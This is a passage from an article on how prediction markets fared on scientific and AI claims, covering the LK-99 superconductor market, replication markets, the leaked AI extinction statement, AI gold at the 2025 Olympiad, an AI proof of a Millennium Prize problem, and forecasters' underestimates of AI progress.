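This is a weighted average that gives more weight to the source with the smaller variance. A supporting paper raises the estimate, a contradicting paper lowers it, and a neutral one does not change it. Papers have a larger effect if their journal has a higher impact factor, a measure of how often researchers cite the journal's papers. Schwarting set a minimum weight for preprints.

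He ran the calculation from two priors, or starting probabilities, of 50% for an observer with no knowledge of the subject and 20% for one with some background and some suspicion. The estimate that started at 20% never went above 30%, and it dropped below 1% by mid-September 2023. The estimate that started at 50% also shrank steadily towards the end.

Schwarting contrasted the 30% ceiling with the peak of about 60% in Ernie's market, which had an earlier deadline. The gap with QuantumObserver's market was much smaller. The later difference is also less impressive than it looks, because the cost of tying up mana helped keep Manifold's price near 4%.

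Hindsight could have influenced the prior, since Schwarting already knew the answer when he chose 20%, and he admitted that the choice was subjective. He also chose how strongly each paper would move the estimate, which helps determine the ceiling. A forecaster in July 2023 might reasonably have picked other settings. Hindsight could also have affected the abstracts, since researchers can revise a preprint after posting it, and the version on Google Scholar in 2024 may have been more cautious than the one traders read.

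The model's training is a less likely source of hindsight. Schwarting does not give a cutoff date for the training data, but Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, four days before the preprints appeared. Unless he used a version trained later, the data could not have included the outcome.

### Replication markets among researchers

Prediction markets have done fairly well on scientific claims when researchers were the traders. Four large projects repeated published studies in psychology, economics and other social sciences, and let researchers bet on the results beforehand. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) reports that the markets correctly predicted the results of 73% of 104 studies.

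A call counted as correct if the final price was at least 50% for a study that replicated, or below 50% for one that did not. By this rule, the LK-99 market would have counted as correct even with a final price of 40%. The 73% therefore cannot show that researchers would have beaten Manifold's crowd.

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) looked at the prices for 103 of the studies. The average final price was 63%, but only 49% of the findings replicated, so academic traders were too optimistic as well. They were right more often about the findings they priced below 50%. Only three of those 31 replicated, whereas about a third of those priced higher failed.

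Traders in the replication markets had much easier conditions than those on Manifold. Organisers recruited them mainly from universities, gave them tokens they could later exchange for money, and supplied the original papers and replication plans. The markets ran for about two weeks. Success had a statistical definition, usually a significant effect in the same direction as the original, and a team had already committed to running the test. Roughly half of the findings held up, so a price of 40% would have been slightly low for one of them, but it was extremely high for a room-temperature superconductor by historical standards.

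The researchers' knowledge probably mattered more than the market mechanism. A simple survey of the same people was right 66% of the time, and the difference from the markets was not statistically significant. Market prices were closer to the outcomes on average, but about 90% of the improvement in their accuracy came within the first 69 trades. Later trades moved prices without consistently making them more accurate, which supports a milder version of Hoel's complaint, that extra trading soon stops adding information.

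## Prediction markets on AI claims since 2023

Two months before the LK-99 preprints appeared, a group of Manifold users bet on a question whose answer they already knew. In 2025, traders betting on whether an AI would win gold at a mathematics contest thought NO was more likely, days before two AIs won gold. The comparisons with LK-99 below are inferences from the markets' rules, prices and outcomes, because the people who wrote about these AI markets were not discussing superconductors.

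### The leaked statement on AI extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Ten days earlier, a Manifold user called Quinesweeper had opened three markets on whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July.

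The May market opened at 50%, and traders who saw no sign of a statement quickly bet it down to 10%. Firstuserhere, a regular user, then began buying YES on little more than a suspicion. The market had so little liquidity that bets of about Ṁ300 made the price spike, and each time other traders pushed it back down. By 23 May, Hyperion, another user, had seen the statement's text, signatories and release date and had told two others. All three bought YES heavily. Firstuserhere later recognised former colleagues among the traders, and they privately confirmed the date.

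Insiders who buy quickly drive up the price of their next purchase, so several agreed not to buy above 55%. Firstuserhere used large limit orders, which fill when somebody else bets NO and so add YES shares without raising the price. A YES share bought at 55% returned an 82% profit within days. The insiders also flooded the comments with memes and copied text, and some users came to think the price was high only as a joke. The price settled around 50%, although a handful of traders were practically certain of the answer.

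Jack, one of Manifold's top forecasters, was 95% sure that somebody had inside information. But he saw Firstuserhere paying up to 90% for June and July shares and mostly no more than 40% for May shares, and concluded that the date was still undecided. He estimated a 55% chance for May, bet NO on it and lost a sizeable amount of mana. Another trader, Mira, privately confronted Firstuserhere and then put more than Ṁ150,000 into YES.

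On the morning of the release, the writer Katja Grace, who had signed the statement, kept refreshing the web page until it went live. Her first bet moved the price from 59% to 92%, 24 minutes before CAIS announced the statement on Twitter. Until then, outsiders could tell from the price that something might be coming, but the price was far lower than the insiders' knowledge justified.

CAIS had asked Quinesweeper to delete the market, but Manifold had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, said afterwards that an early leak could have left the organisation without a press release ready. Real-money markets have raised similar worries. According to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, Norwegian officials investigated a surge of bets placed on María Corina Machado hours before she won the 2025 Nobel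 Peace Prize.

CAIS had already decided to publish, so anyone it told could know the answer. Nobody trading on LK-99 could have had such knowledge, because nobody had properly tested whether the material was a superconductor. Even the Korean researchers, who knew their samples best, were wrong about it. A physicist with an unpublished measurement might have predicted the next day's price, but one failed sample did not settle the question.

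### Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students attempt six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. In February 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would earn a gold medal by 2025 under contest conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later bet against LK-99, gave more than 16%. If their forecasts had been exactly 8% and 16%, a gold medal would have supported Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by 2 to 1, while a failure would have supported Christiano's by only 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1.

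Austin Chen set up a Manifold market on the disagreement, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, and announced it in a comment on Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The market drew about 2,900 traders and Ṁ5 million in volume. Its price jumped by at least 20 points around the time Google DeepMind announced a silver-medal score in July 2024. It stood at 82% at one point in 2025 but was down to 45% by 12 July, a week before the news.

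Skeptical Manifold traders pointed out that AI systems were bad at combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, and that OpenAI's o3 model did poorly on olympiad problems. DeepMind's 2024 system had also needed days for some of its answers.

On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 points out of 42. The software developer Willison (2025) noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google followed two days later with the same score, graded by the contest's officials. Both systems solved the first five problems and missed the sixth, a hard combinatorics problem. The doubters were right about combinatorics, but 35 points was exactly enough for gold.

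Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) that prediction markets had considered an AI gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad unlikely. A price of 45% on a market that resolves YES has a Brier score of (0.45 − 1)², or about 0.30, where lower is better. The LK-99 market's score at 40% was 0.16. The earlier Olympiad price of 82% would have scored 0.03, so that forecast got worse as the contest approached.

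Part of this was luck, however. Epoch AI argued in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond anything AI had solved. If one more problem had been like the sixth, the same systems could have missed gold, so 45% might have been a fair price before anyone had seen the problems.

Forecasts over several years are better evidence that people expected too little of AI. In a series that Mowshowitz quoted, the median predicted date for an AI to win gold was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024. The date moved earlier every year, but even the last forecast was too late. By contrast, LK-99's price had risen above 30% on a calculation and a video, then collapsed once laboratories reported their results.

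Before the exam, insiders could know how strong a system was but not whether it would win. Even this advantage was limited. OpenAI's Noam Brown said the result surprised many of the company's own researchers. After the exam, some people knew the result for days before it was announced. Companies cooperating with the contest met its officials on 16 July and agreed to delay their announcements, at first until 28 July. During that time, an employee could have traded while nearly certain of the result, as Hyperion had done in the statement market.

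### One result, different payouts

The Olympiad market would resolve YES if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. This gave them much the same discretion that QuantumObserver had over LK-99. Christiano published detailed conditions in advance. The AI had to solve enough problems, with no partial credit, and finish each day's problems within four and a half hours. Its developers could not adjust it after seeing the questions, or enter a hundred versions and report the best one. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

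The deadline remained ambiguous. Christiano had meant an AI built before the 2025 contest, but Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025". An AI built in October and tested on July's problems would have met only Yudkowsky's looser wording, and Christiano said he would have raised his estimate to 10% for that wording. The July results made the difference unimportant. Manifold had nevertheless cancelled a sweepstakes version of the market. When a trader asked why it had closed, another Manifold user answered that the criteria were not good enough for a sweepstakes market.

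Markets with other wording resolved differently on the same results. The mathematics option in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, a small market covering several subjects, had resolved YES by 22 July. A week later, Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved NO because it required a model that some members of the public could already use.

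YES buyers in the Polymarket version lost real money. The headline condition was that any AI win a gold medal by the end of 2025, but the rules named two sources for the decision, the IMO Grand Challenge and a separate AI mathematics prize. The Grand Challenge required the AI to be open-source before the contest, and OpenAI's model was unreleased. Two companies had reached a gold-medal score, but Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* lists late YES trades at 0.1 cents, in a market with $1 million in volume. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* records the slang "rulescuck" for someone who predicts well and loses on a technicality.

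LK-99 failed so completely that the details of QuantumObserver's rules never mattered. Wording matters more when the predicted event happens, because the event must meet every condition in the contract.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof can be even quicker to test than an exam result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and whether their solutions can break down was one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million since 2000. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system showed that solutions can break down. The system found the proof on 5 September 2026, 88 hours after the company started its AI agents on the task. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), translating the proof into Lean, a language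 in which a computer can check every step, and verifying it took another 17 hours.

If a proof passes in the proof checker Lean, it will pass no matter who runs the program. LK-99 had no such check, since a failed test could always mean that the sample was badly made.

Insiders can still have an advantage when a claim can be checked quickly. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been working on related problems for almost a year and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI began its own effort after hearing rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved. In a market on such a proof, people close to the work could have traded for days or weeks before the public knew about it.

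The rules could also delay a payout until long after the checking is finished. OpenAI said it would not seek the prize, and the Millennium awards for the AI-assisted solutions were still unclaimed on 3 December 2026, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). A contract that required the award would still have been unresolved three months after the proof.

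Manifold's market *Will Artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2050?* was at about 70% in October 2025. A single Ṁ5 bet moved it from 71% to 68%, so the price reflects the views of a few people and cannot be compared with the price in a market with 6,600 traders.

### Forecasters who expected too little from AI

The error at the Olympiad fits a wider pattern that the writer Benjamin Todd described in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He scored mainly surveys, expert panels and individual forecasts, including his own, and did not test whether market prices had the same bias.

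Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. Experts came closer but also expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054, but AI did so in 2026. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

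| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
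| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on both benchmarks. He attributes his errors partly to uncertainty about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He had also misread how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

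Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against an actual score of 40.7%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the median forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%. *AI 2027* described a scenario of very rapid progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of its pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. *2025 in AI predictions* also lists a forecaster who gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium problem during 2025; this happened, but only after the year had ended.

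General scepticism worked much worse for AI than for LK-99. The record of earlier superconductor claims favoured NO, but AI benchmark scores had been rising for years, so someone who treated each new prediction as hype was ignoring the best evidence available.

### What scientists make of these markets

Richard Borghesi, who studies prediction markets at the University of South Florida, told *Nature* for a June 2026 article, reprinted in *Scientific American*, that the markets can be "potentially helpful forecasting supplements" in science. He thinks they are less informative when traders lack specialist knowledge, and warned that a price may reflect a passing mood or the contract's wording.

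One of the article's examples resembles LK-99. After a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year at 19%. By June the price had fallen to 5%, with about $14 million traded, although an infectious-disease researcher called the chance of a global outbreak "very, very low". Bill Hanage, a Harvard epidemiologist, thought such bets do show how the public feels.

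Polymarket put the chance of a quantum computer breaking Bitcoin's encryption at 3% by the end of 2026 and 16% by the end of 2027. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought these timeframes were probably too optimistic. The 3% may partly reflect the same reluctance to tie up money that kept the LK-99 market near 4%.

Traders did better on a climate question than on LK-99. They put the chance of 2026 becoming the hottest year on record at 34% on Polymarket and 32% on Kalshi, close to the 28% that the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather calculated from temperature data. Traders could compare their prices with Hausfather's figure, whereas the physicists who publicly doubted LK-99 had not offered a probability.
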